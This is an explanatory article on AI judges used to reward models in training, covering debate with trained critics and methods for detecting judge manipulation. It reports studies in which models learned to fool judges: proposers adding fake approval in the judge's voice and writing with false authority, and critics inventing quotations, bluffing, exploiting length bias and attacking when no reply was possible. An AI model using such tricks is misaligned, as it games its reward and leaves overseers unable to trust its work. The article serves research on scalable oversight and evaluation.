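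Choosing the most damaging critique was hardly better than using an ordinary one. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's ratings over many critiques appeared to help much more than picking the harshest. Training a critic to win might therefore help less than asking for several critiques, although the main experiments covered only 28 problems and their results were too uncertain to rule out a small effect.

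One published example shows why the harshest critique isn't necessarily the best. A program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a tree. For a tree with a centre and two neighbours, the formula gives 6. When one critique calculated that 6 was correct, the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. When another calculated that the true value was 4, the judge gave it no chance.

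Both critiques were wrong. The first step always reaches a neighbour, the second returns to the centre, and it takes three more steps on average to reach the other neighbour, for an average total of 5. The program was incorrect, but the judge rejected it because of a mistaken calculation. This judge had to answer in one word, so it couldn't write out the arithmetic to check it. In a separate test on code, letting the judge reason first didn't change the main findings about critics and rebuttals.

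### When fact-checking makes debate worse

In a small experiment with Llama models, a limited amount of fact-checking made a judge's verdicts worse. A researcher had a model write descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the relevant description and debated each question, one defending the correct answer and the other a plausible wrong one. The judge couldn't read the description, but could ask another copy of the model whether the text supported a claim.

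The table shows how often the dishonest debater won. Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for 20 checks, which comes from 39.

| Checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

The researcher read the debates in which checking had changed a correct verdict to a wrong one and noticed two kinds of mistake. The 70B judge often asked about an honest claim that was true or nearly true and got the answer "no". For instance, it asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text confirmed the payment but didn't mention whether it was disputed, so the right reply was that the text didn't address the claim. The judge then distrusted the honest debater.

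The 8B judge more often picked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater. Once the fact-checker had confirmed the claim, the judge concluded that the debater's whole argument was sound. A dishonest debater could exploit this by surrounding one false inference with accurate details.

The unreliable replies are partly a flaw in the experiment, and a better fact-checker might avoid them. Choosing the wrong claim to check is harder to fix, because the judge has to understand the argument well enough to know which claim determines whether it holds. The critic in the tree problem made that choice for the judge by pointing to the one assumption that mattered.

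More checks may solve the problem, but the perfect score with 20 checks is weak evidence that they do. If the judge still made mistakes 5.3% of the time, as it did with five checks, it would have about a 12% chance of judging all 39 debates correctly.

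## What happens when models are trained to win the judge's approval?

A model trained to win a judge's approval gets better at winning it, but after a while its answers often get worse. In Google DeepMind's experiments, adding a critic that was rewarded when the judge rejected an answer largely prevented this decline. But the critic also learned to manipulate the judge, and in early trials the answering model's accuracy collapsed until the researchers limited how much the critic could write.

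### Early evidence from human raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on rewards meant to imitate human ratings. They then paid people to check the models' work, with a limit of three minutes for an answer about a long story and ten minutes for a program. After the training, people approved more of the work, although hardly more of it was correct. In one test on stories, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by about 18 percentage points.

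Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the set-up probably caused much of this. The training software cut the stories so short that, in more than 85% of cases, the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model didn't receive the story. Training could therefore teach the model to sound convincing but was unlikely to teach it to answer correctly.

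When Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the tests with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign of reward hacking. They didn't repeat the study with people. They accept that training on human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead, but they think these experiments provide little evidence of how often ordinary training has that effect.

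### Training without an opponent

The later experiment by Kenton and colleagues avoids this fault by using mathematics problems, which contain all the information needed to solve them. The problems resemble those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The proposer, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, reasons in private, then writes a solution. Its reward, r, is the share of the frozen Flash Lite judge's eight votes that go in its favour. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

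In the runs without a critic, reward and accuracy rose together at first. Accuracy then peaked and fell while the reward kept rising. The judge's MCC, which measures how well its verdicts match the truth, declined steadily. The proposer had begun to add comments to its solutions in the voice of the judge, or of the critic it had been told to expect. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. The proposer also wrote with more authority, took more shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

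One late solution was for a problem about a boss who puts nine letters, in order, on top of a pile during the day. A secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch, we know only that the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would arrive after lunch and be typed first. The order would then depend only on which of the first seven letters remained, giving 2^7 = 128 orders.

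But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or it may arrive after some of the others have gone. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9: it is already done, or it takes one of k + 1 places in the order. The correct total is

Σ C(7, k) × (k + 2) = 704, for k from 0 to 7

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k letters from seven. The proposer's solution continued with imagined approval from both the critic and the judge. The real judge then repeated the faulty steps and accepted the answer.

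### A weak judge or a widening gap?

Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. The cause could be that the model has become more capable than the judge, or that the judge is poor to begin with. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate these explanations by training two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. Wang used eight frozen judges in 12 pairings. The table shows how the smaller model's answers changed over 150 training steps with three judges from the same family.

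| Judge's parameters | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

None of the 12 pairings improved accuracy by more than four percentage points on average at any stage. Training the larger model on the correct answers raised its accuracy by about five points, so its lack of progress with the judges was at least partly due to the judges themselves. The smaller model made no clear progress even with the correct answers, but that can't explain why its accuracy fell so far under the weaker judges.

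The better a judge was at telling right answers from wrong ones before training, the less the model eventually fooled it. The judge's lead over the model seemed to matter less. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead started accepting large numbers of wrong answers 3.5 times sooner. With only 12 pairings, though, Wang couldn't formally separate the two explanations. Almost all the judges were larger than the model in training, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when the model is clearly more capable than its judge.

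Most of the wrong answers in Wang's experiment looked like ordinary solutions. In one that the strongest judge accepted, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. A developer who searched only for strange text, such as comments in the judge's voice, would miss this kind of false acceptance.

### Which weaknesses does training find?

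A judge may have a weakness that training never exploits, because the model never produces the text that would exploit it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which weakness a model will exploit first by calculating its exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × chance that the model produces the pattern × chance that the judge accepts it

Suppose a judge accepts one worthless pattern 90% of the time and another 30% of the time. The model produces the first in one answer out of 10,000 and the second in one out of 100. With 256 answers per training step, the first pattern earns a reward about once every 43 steps, and the second about three times every four steps. The second pattern will probably spread sooner, even though the judge rejects it more often.

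This prediction was right in all 12 of the main runs in which a model exploited the judge. A prediction based on the judge's false acceptances alone was right in only six. But these patterns appeared in only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model, so Lyu and colleagues first taught the models to produce them more often. In comparison runs without this preparation, no model exploited the judge within 300 training steps.

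The models exploited the judge only on hard problems. The training algorithm compares each answer with the others to the same problem. If the judge accepts one answer out of eight, that answer scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, but if it accepts six, each scores only about 0.5 above. Training therefore reinforces a trick most strongly on problems that the model can rarely solve honestly.

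### Adding a critic

In Kenton and colleagues' debates, the critic reads the proposer's solution and writes a short critique, and the judge reads both before voting. If the proposer's reward is r, the critic's is 1 − r. One model plays both roles under different instructions, and each role gets roughly half the training examples.

The table shows peak accuracy on problems that the model hadn't seen in training.

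| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Training on the correct answers shows roughly how well the model could do with a perfect judge. The critic recovered a little under half of the difference between that and the judge alone. Using one more decimal place:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

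The 45% is uncertain because the figure for correct answers comes from a single run. If the true figure were at the lower end of the researchers' 95% interval, about 75.9%, the same gain would be 66% of the difference. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is too high because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

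The two-point gain is modest and matters less than what happened after the peak. Accuracy fell as training continued without a critic, but with one it stayed near its peak, and the judge's MCC remained stable for much longer. A developer without correct answers to check against can't see when accuracy peaks, so can't know when to stop. Debate makes stopping too late much less harmful. But it takes longer to reach the peak, partly because the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable.

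In one debate, the critic worked as intended. The problem asked for the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. The proposer answered about 15.86, close to the true minimum of about 15.97. The critic objected that the solution relied on a value that no three positive numbers could produce. The judge worked out that the solution required a certain quantity to equal 3, found that it was about 3.62, and rejected the answer.

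In another debate, the critic claimed that a correct solution to a logarithm problem contradicted itself. The judge worked through the algebra and accepted the solution.

### Weaker judges and misleading instructions

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the proposer very quickly learned to fool this judge. A critique slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and letting the proposer reply to the critique slowed it further. With both the critique and the reply, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge had been with a critique alone.

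The normal judge gained nothing from the extra rebuttal. Elasky and colleagues also found no measurable benefit from rebuttals in debates between models not trained to debate. Rebuttals may therefore be worth adding mainly when the judge can do very little by itself.

In another test, the researchers told the proposer to give a wrong final answer and convince the judge that it was right. At first the proposer obeyed, sometimes clumsily, as in one solution that included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". But the reward depended only on the judge's approval, and solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win it than disguising a mistake. In the runs without a critic, the proposer learned to disregard the instruction about a fifth of the way through training. Accuracy eventually reached about the same peak as usual, and it held up better afterwards in the runs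 with a critic.

When the researchers told both players to mislead the weakened judge, the proposer's accuracy still peaked at roughly the normal level, but the critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge's verdicts were worse. Kenton and colleagues consider this a fairly mild test. Training can easily overcome an instruction in a prompt, but it might have more trouble with a habit of misleading learned in earlier training. The result also doesn't show that debate makes a model more honest, because a correct answer was the easier way to win.

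### Why tricks spread further than skill

What a model learns about fooling a judge seems to carry over to new problems more easily than what it learns about mathematics. Kenton and colleagues' model earned much more reward on the training problems than on new ones when it was rewarded for correct answers. The gap was much smaller when the reward came from the judge, with or without a critic.

They then repeated the training with only a fifth of the problems. The difference grew a lot when the reward was based on correct answers, but only a little when it came from the judge. Reward hacking also started sooner.

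Their explanation is that a judge may make much the same errors whatever the problem, while mathematical skills apply only to certain problems. Suppose there are 1,000 training problems. A method for counting arrangements might help with 20 of them, while an authoritative tone might help with all 1,000, so training has 50 times as many opportunities to reinforce the tone. Unlike the counting method, the tone will also work on a geometry problem the model has never seen.

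This would make judge hacking hard to contain. Even if a developer removed most of the problems on which the judge is easy to fool, what the model learned from the few left might spread to other problems. Similar scores on old and new problems could also mislead developers, who often take them as a sign that a model has learned something general. Here, part of what the model had learned was how to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues say they don't yet fully understand the difference and are still investigating it.

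### Fixed critics and other alternatives

Two simpler ways of helping the judge did worse than the runs without a critic. In one, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem and chose the one it considered better. The researchers hoped that seeing a correct solution would make an incorrect one less convincing, but reward hacking set in faster because the judge's choices depended on things other than correctness.

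In the other, the proposer had to write short, numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell more steeply. The researchers suspect that following the format used up capacity the model needed for the mathematics.

In preliminary trials, neither debates that could end in a draw nor debates with a fixed critic did better than having no critic. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. In *RLAC*, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise found that critics that kept learning worked better than fixed ones when they trained models to write factual text and code.

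By contrast, Arcadia Alignment found in a simulation of debate training that selecting the most damaging critiques was hardly better than using ordinary ones. The simulation may have missed the main benefit of a critic that learns. The model never changed, so a trick that worked on one problem couldn't spread to others, a limitation Arcadia Alignment acknowledges. In real training, the proposer can gradually learn what a fixed critic overlooks.

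### The critic hacks the judge too

In early trials, the critic had no length limit. Its critiques grew much longer, it won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The judge was biased towards longer text, and the critic had learned to exploit that. Kenton and colleagues then penalised critiques over 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think debate training will lead to judge hacking, at least with current models, unless something restrains the players.

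The limits stopped the collapse but didn't make the critic honest. Its standard instructions were to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. Early in training, it often confirmed them, but by the end it rarely conceded anything and behaved just like a critic instructed to attack.

The critic's reward explains why. Suppose the judge would give a correct solution seven votes out of eight. A critic that agrees with it earns 0.125, while a critic whose objection turns two of those votes against the solution earns 0.375, even if the objection is false.

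Some of the objections identified real flaws, such as skipped steps or unjustified claims. Others were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. With a limit of 150 words, the critic used more bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate. Against the weakened judge, it relied mostly on bluffs, such as inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. When the proposer could reply, it responded with capital letters and accusations of its own.

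Explaining a subtle error may take more than the 150 words the limits allow. The limits also don't remove the critic's advantage of speaking after the proposer. The critic can search a finished solution for whatever will seem most suspicious to the judge, while the proposer has to anticipate every possible attack.

### Agreeing first and attacking last

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), whose critics could write more. Wells and colleagues trained an open-weight model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on competition problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. Each message could be up to 768 tokens, or perhaps 500 words. In one version, the critic wrote a single critique, while in the other, the proposer replied to the critique and the critic then wrote a final message.

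The proposer's accuracy rose during training in both versions. It ended up higher than in training without a critic but lower than in training on the correct answers. But in the longer version, the judge's verdicts became much worse after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct proposals.

The critic had learned to condemn nearly everything in strong, emotional language. In the longer version, it also learned to call a proposal correct in its first message and incorrect in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. This easily swayed the weak judge. A judge as capable as the debaters showed the same trend, but more gradually.

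Proposals improved even though the judge was rejecting good ones, because training depends on how a proposal scores compared with other attempts at the same problem. Correct proposals only have to score better than wrong ones. Suppose 80 out of 100 proposals are correct, and the critic's attacks change the judge's verdicts as follows.

| | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proposals accepted | 90% | 20% |
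| Wrong proposals accepted | 40% | 5% |
| Judge's accuracy | 84% | 35% |
| Judge's MCC | 0.50 | 0.16 |

The later judge is right only about a third of the time, but a correct proposal is still four times as likely to succeed as a wrong one, so training can still improve the proposals, though with a weaker signal. If the critic got the judge to reject everything, there would be no signal. This may be what happened in Kenton and colleagues' early trials without a word limit, where the critic won almost every debate.

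The two teams draw different lessons from the critic's behaviour. Kenton and colleagues find their results encouraging because the judge's verdicts stayed fairly stable and the proposer kept its accuracy. Wells and colleagues also see promise in the better proposals, but think the judge hacking may be their most important finding. They have reason to be cautious about the improvement, since it came from one random seed and they had put more work into the instructions for the debates than into those for training without a critic.

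Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the choice of problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems Wells and colleagues used and judge solutions to them, so there was less left to learn. Critique length may also matter, because Wells and colleagues let critics write at least three times as much as Kenton and colleagues did.

### Does it matter if the critic lies?

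Kenton and colleagues mostly don't mind if training makes the critic dishonest, because a developer would afterwards use only the proposer's first answer, not the rest of the debate. In their post about the work, they compare the ideal critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, a harsh critic is useful because it forces the proposer to give a solution that can withstand any attack. Wells and colleagues also accept that a dishonest critic might be tolerable if the quality of the proposals is all that matters.

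The critic and the proposer are the same model, which is one reason to worry. Kenton and colleagues want accurate rewards mainly because rewarding bad conduct on one task may make a model more willing to behave badly on others. A critic that gets a higher reward by inventing quotations is being rewarded for bad conduct. The researchers list debate training's effect on deception as a subject for further research. Using separate models might reduce this risk, but it would take twice as much memory.

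A dishonest critic would also be less useful after training. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a developer could occasionally run a full debate on a deployed model's answer to catch bad behaviour. But if the critic attacks every answer, the developer learns nothing from the attack itself, and somebody still has to check whether the objection is true. In a field without clear answers, checking may be as hard as judging the original work.

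Harsh criticism may also favour answers that are easy to defend over answers that are right. In mathematics, right answers are usually easy to defend, because a correct solution can show every step. But a good judgement about a research plan might rest on many small considerations, and a critic could make any one of them look weak.

### What the researchers want to change

Wells and colleagues suggest penalising the critic heavily when the proposer can show that an objection is baseless. They also suggest having both sides write their final statements at the same time. The penalty would work only if the judge could recognise a baseless objection, which their weak judge failed to do. Simultaneous statements don't depend on the judge's ability, and they would stop the critic from saving its attack until the proposer can no longer reply. Wells and colleagues expect that fixing one failure may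 expose another.

Kenton and colleagues want to replace the word limits with something that lets the critic explain itself without giving it new ways to exploit the judge. They mention different debate formats, extra rules in the judge's instructions and stronger judges. They also plan to try debate on tasks without clear answers. In place of ground truth, they suggest using a more powerful judge that takes no part in the training. This would help only if that judge didn't share the weaker one's blind spots.

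A protocol with better theoretical guarantees doesn't necessarily avoid these problems. Guan and Hou report that the models they trained on prover-estimator debate settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information.

Rewarding the critic for honesty isn't enough either. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept the proposer fixed and used the correct answers to train only the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded for classifying them correctly, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict.

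They suspect that the judge's votes were too erratic to learn from, or that the judge was too reluctant to change its mind. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that, without training, a critic helps only if it can classify answers better than the judge. Kenton and colleagues' critic could learn to do this, but it still had trouble convincing the judge.

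## How can you tell whether a judge has been manipulated?

The most reliable test for manipulation is to repeatedly compare the judge's verdicts with correct labels as the judged model trains. If the judge approves more answers while its verdicts match the labels less well, something is probably misleading it. Other checks help identify the cause, and some don't require labels.

### Why the approval rate can't settle it

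A judge's approval rate can rise because the answers have improved or because they have become better at fooling it. Suppose the judge from the first section's example, which marked 200 answers, later marks another 200 from the same model.

| | First batch | Later batch |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 110 of 120 | 108 of 110 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30 of 80 | 62 of 90 |
| Approval rate | 70% | 85% |
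| Answers that are correct | 60% | 55% |
| Judge's MCC | 0.58 | 0.41 |

The model has got slightly worse, and the judge now accepts 69% of wrong answers, up from 37.5%. If c is the share of answers that are correct, then

approval rate = c × (share of correct answers accepted) + (1 − c) × (share of wrong answers accepted)

The developer sees only how often the judge approves the model's answers. An approval rate of 85% could come from a model that is right 55% of the time and often fools the judge, or from one that is right 88% of the time and faces a judge whose error rates haven't changed. Asking the judge how confident it is doesn't help much, because a persuasive wrong answer can also raise its confidence.

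### A labelled sample kept out of training

The developer therefore needs some answers that people or a program have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a set labelled by people to estimate the judge's sensitivity (the share of correct answers it accepts) and specificity (the share of wrong ones it rejects). Rearranging the formula above then gives the share of answers that are really correct:

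c = (approval rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the first batch, the judge's sensitivity was 0.917 and its specificity 0.625, which gives the correct figure of 60%. Applying the same rates to the later batch gives 88%, when the true figure is 55%, so the labels have to come from the model's current answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns similarly about using one set of labels to compare two models, and a model late in training is in effect a different model from the one at the start.

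The model shouldn't train on the labelled questions, and the developer shouldn't use them to adjust the judge's instructions. Otherwise the judge may be more accurate on those questions than on others.

Labels are expensive, so a developer may be able to check only a sample. If an expert checks 100 accepted answers from a large batch and finds 20 wrong, the estimated false share is 20%, with a margin of error of

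1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) ≈ 0.08

The true share is probably between 12% and 28%, and halving the margin of error would take a sample of 400 answers. In the two batches above, the false share of accepted answers rose from 21% to 36%. Two samples of 100 would detect a change of that size only about two times in three. The developer should also sample rejected answers, especially if a critic is rewarded for getting answers rejected.

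A judge can agree closely with human labels overall and still have a bias that changes the result. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a student tests whether a feedback tool works better when it writes plainly. The judge's scores on 60 items show no real difference between the two versions, and they agree closely with human scores on a labelled sample. But the judge rewards length, and plain writing is shorter. After a correction based on the labelled sample, the plain version comes out ahead. The correction works even if the student doesn't know what the bias is.

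### Tracking the judge over time

Repeating the measurement during training shows whether the judge's verdicts are getting worse. In the example, false acceptance rose by 31 percentage points, give or take 14, so the rise is probably not due to chance. The larger number of wrong answers doesn't explain the fall in MCC either. If the judge had accepted the same shares of correct and wrong answers as before, its MCC would have been 0.57.

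The MCC can fall because the model's answers changed, the questions became harder, or someone edited the judge's instructions. Keeping the judge, its instructions and the test questions fixed rules out the last two explanations, leaving a change in the answers. Even then, we can't tell from the figures whether the model planned to mislead the judge or training merely favoured answers that did.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast a judge's MCC declines may matter more than where it starts. They use this to explain why their weakened judge, given a critique and a reply, did nearly as well as the normal judge given only a critique. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but declined at a similar rate.

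Testing a judge once before using it in training is a poor way to tell whether it will be manipulated. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger one, gpt-oss-120b. Some of the small judges reasoned before scoring, and others gave a score directly. This training made the two types perform much more similarly on a fixed test. But when the researchers used the small judges to train other models, the ones that didn't reason soon led to reward hacking that the larger judge could detect. Models trained with the reasoning judges received high scores from the larger judge too, though for a worrying reason.

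### Planting wrong answers

A developer can mix known wrong answers in with the real ones and count how many the judge accepts. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses 21 judges to monitor its products' messages. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) reports that only 0.6% of the judges' flags were correct at first. The share rose to 49% after the company softened the marking criteria, changed some judge models and required repeated runs to agree before raising a flag. The company also planted a set of egregious failures and confirmed that all 21 judges still caught the worst cases.

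Egregious failures are easy to catch, though. Apollo Research (2026) made a more varied test by inserting targeted failures into real AI coding sessions, and evaluated judges on 2,904 sessions in total. A perfect score on such a test is still weak evidence that a judge catches other kinds of error. Even for the kinds tested, a judge that catches all 50 planted errors could still miss about 6% in the long run. Training also favours the errors that the judge misses, which people may not think to plant.

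Having the judge grade wrong answers saved from the start of training helps show whether the judge or the answers have changed. Suppose it still accepts about 37% of the old answers but accepts 69% of new wrong answers. The judge is then as strict as before, and the new answers are harder for it to reject. If it accepts more of the old ones too, the cause is more likely to be a change in the judge or its instructions.

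Researchers can also plant a known bias in a judge and check whether a detection system finds it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed for doing this and an automated system that looks for reward hacking in the training transcripts.

### Changing how an answer looks

A judge is responding to something other than the content if its verdict changes when only the author's name, the order of two answers or the style is different. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik) tested five judge models this way. Bias scores for style ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly because judges favoured formatted text over plain prose. Bias scores for order were at most 0.04. Three of the judges preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral, so a developer has to test the judge it uses.

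A judge that always picks the first answer it sees will give the same verdict if asked the same question twice, so its bias only shows when someone swaps the order of the answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran about 541,000 judgements with 21 judges and found that high consistency can mask a bias towards one position.

These tests reveal a weakness but not whether the judged model exploits it. To check, the developer could take the 62 wrong answers that the judge accepted and rewrite them in a plain style without changing any claims. If the judge then rejected 30 of them, presentation would account for about half of those false acceptances. The developer would also need to rewrite the 108 correct answers that the judge accepted, in case the judge tends to reject the plain style even when the answer is right. Rewriting won't expose a wrong answer that already looks ordinary, such as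 one with a small arithmetic error.

### Asking a judge from another family

A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to agreement between judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

*Play Favorites* (2025) reports that some judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, inflated the scores of their own answers and those of related models. This is a reason to choose a judge from a different developer than the judged model's. In Apollo Research's tests, averaging scores from different judge models worked better than running one model several times.

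During training, the warning sign is a growing gap between the approval rates of the judge that provides the reward and a second judge. The second judge must take no part in the reward, or the model will learn its weaknesses too. Disagreement doesn't show which judge is right, so the developer should have a person review the disputed answers. Agreement is harder to interpret because the same answer may have fooled both judges.

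### Reading the judge's reviews

Transcripts show how the judge reached its verdicts, so a reader can look for signs that it checked the answer, such as a calculation the answer didn't contain, a new test case or an attempt to contradict a claim. A judge that only restates the answer's steps has given no evidence that they are right. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues suggest an audit before deployment that tests, among other things, whether the judge verifies a critic's claims.

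Short reviews are a weaker sign of manipulation. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without a critic, the judge's reviews got shorter as its verdicts got worse. But the weakened judge's reviews got shorter in every format, including those where its verdicts worsened less.

Judges can also write out checks that they haven't made. One test is to change a number in a correct solution so that the next step no longer follows. A judge that checks the step should object, while one that is copying will probably repeat the new number and approve. This tests the judge's behaviour directly, but it has the same limits as other planted errors because someone chose the mistake.

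### When a long rulebook looks like manipulation

Some judges become more lenient when they have more rules to apply, even if the answers stay the same. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (November 2026), Liao, Nadeem and colleagues reported that judges given many rules often miss a breach that they catch when given only the relevant one. The researchers call this multi-rule inconsistency.

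In one case, a parent asked whether it was safe to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep. The AI answered that melatonin was generally safe and that it would probably try it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a breach when it judged this answer against a single rule about regulated advice. It found none when it had all 57 rules from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, including that one. In another case, a model told someone who felt "buzzed" to take over driving from someone drunker. GPT-OSS-120B found that this broke a rule against encouraging illicit behaviour when it checked that rule alone, but not when it checked all 57.

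The inconsistency grew with the number of rules for every model that Liao and colleagues tested, and was almost always towards leniency. Training the judge for consistency and making the rules clearer both helped, but asking judges to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help.

If someone adds 40 rules between two batches, the judge may approve more answers, accept more wrong ones and have a lower MCC, as in the worked example. A developer could easily mistake these changes for manipulation. The simplest check is to have the judge mark the first batch again with the new rulebook. Those answers haven't changed, so any increase in false acceptance must come from the rules or from the judge's random variation, which a few repeat runs would reveal.

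The developer can also have the judge recheck accepted answers against one rule at a time. If this turns up a breach, the rulebook's length may be why the judge missed it earlier. But separate checks produce more false alarms. If each of 57 checks had an independent 1% chance of wrongly finding a breach, together they would flag 44% of acceptable answers. When the two verdicts differ, a person still has to decide which is right.

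### Google's advice

Google published guidance on auditing AI judges in October 2026. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), Google advises developers to run the judge repeatedly on the same output to see whether its scores are stable, compare its scores with those of human experts using measures that correct for chance agreement, and use more than one judge. Google suggests giving each judge a single criterion, such as accuracy or tone, so that polished writing doesn't raise the scores for other criteria. It also recommends having at least two different models judge each output.

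One common measure that corrects for chance is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In the worked example, the judge's agreement with the correct labels falls from 80% to 68%, which might not cause alarm, but kappa falls from 0.57 to 0.31. Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa on MT-Bench, a widely used test of judges.

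The comparison with experts is the most useful part for detecting manipulation. Checking whether scores are stable helps less, because unstable scores usually point to vague criteria and a judge can be fooled the same way every time. Google also suggests using agreement between models to spot deterioration without immediate human review, but this fails if the judged model has learned a trick that works on both.

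### When there is no answer key

For tasks without correct labels to compare against, such as medical advice or research plans, a developer can check a judge against stronger judges. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini awarding credit for each criterion on a list. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of newly credited criteria that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected. That share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. When a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, awarded the credit in training, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

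The panel's verdicts were plausible, but they could still be wrong. The panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, with a macro-F1 of about 0.80. On a separate medical test, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini also got worse, losing a quarter of its earlier gain.

The panel used the same criteria, so it couldn't detect faults in them. Even when the model was trained with the better judge, judges using the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges asked for an overall opinion preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. A developer should therefore ask some judges for an overall opinion without showing them the criteria.

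Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers with the criteria in its prompt, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the criteria. This gap narrows as the model learns to meet the criteria without being shown them. When the gap stopped narrowing, the panel's scores had usually stopped rising too, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 in the four main runs. But the researchers tested this measure against the panel, so it may miss the same problems the panel misses.

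Checking with a stronger judge can fail badly, as Liu and colleagues' experiment shows. They trained Llama-3.1-8B against a reasoning judge with only 4 billion parameters, and the model learned to produce misleading outputs that also won high scores from gpt-oss-120b. The small judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, so the two may have shared weaknesses. But the outputs also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training and preferred them to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time on a creative writing test. A developer who saw all three judges agree would have thought the training had succeeded.

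Human experts provide a more independent check, but they make mistakes too. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong, and experts mislabel 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, they will report about 14% as wrong. Checking more answers won't correct this error. Having two experts label each answer separately, without seeing the judge's verdict, would at least show how often they disagree. Experts also need enough time to check the claims, or they may be persuaded by the same things as the judge.

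Mixing in questions with known answers would show whether the judge still works on those questions, but not whether it is equally reliable on the rest. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be much harder to recognise on subjective tasks than in mathematics. If an answer misleads the judge, its stand-in and the experts, none of these comparisons will reveal it. Nobody knows how common such answers are, because counting them would require the correct answers, which are not available.
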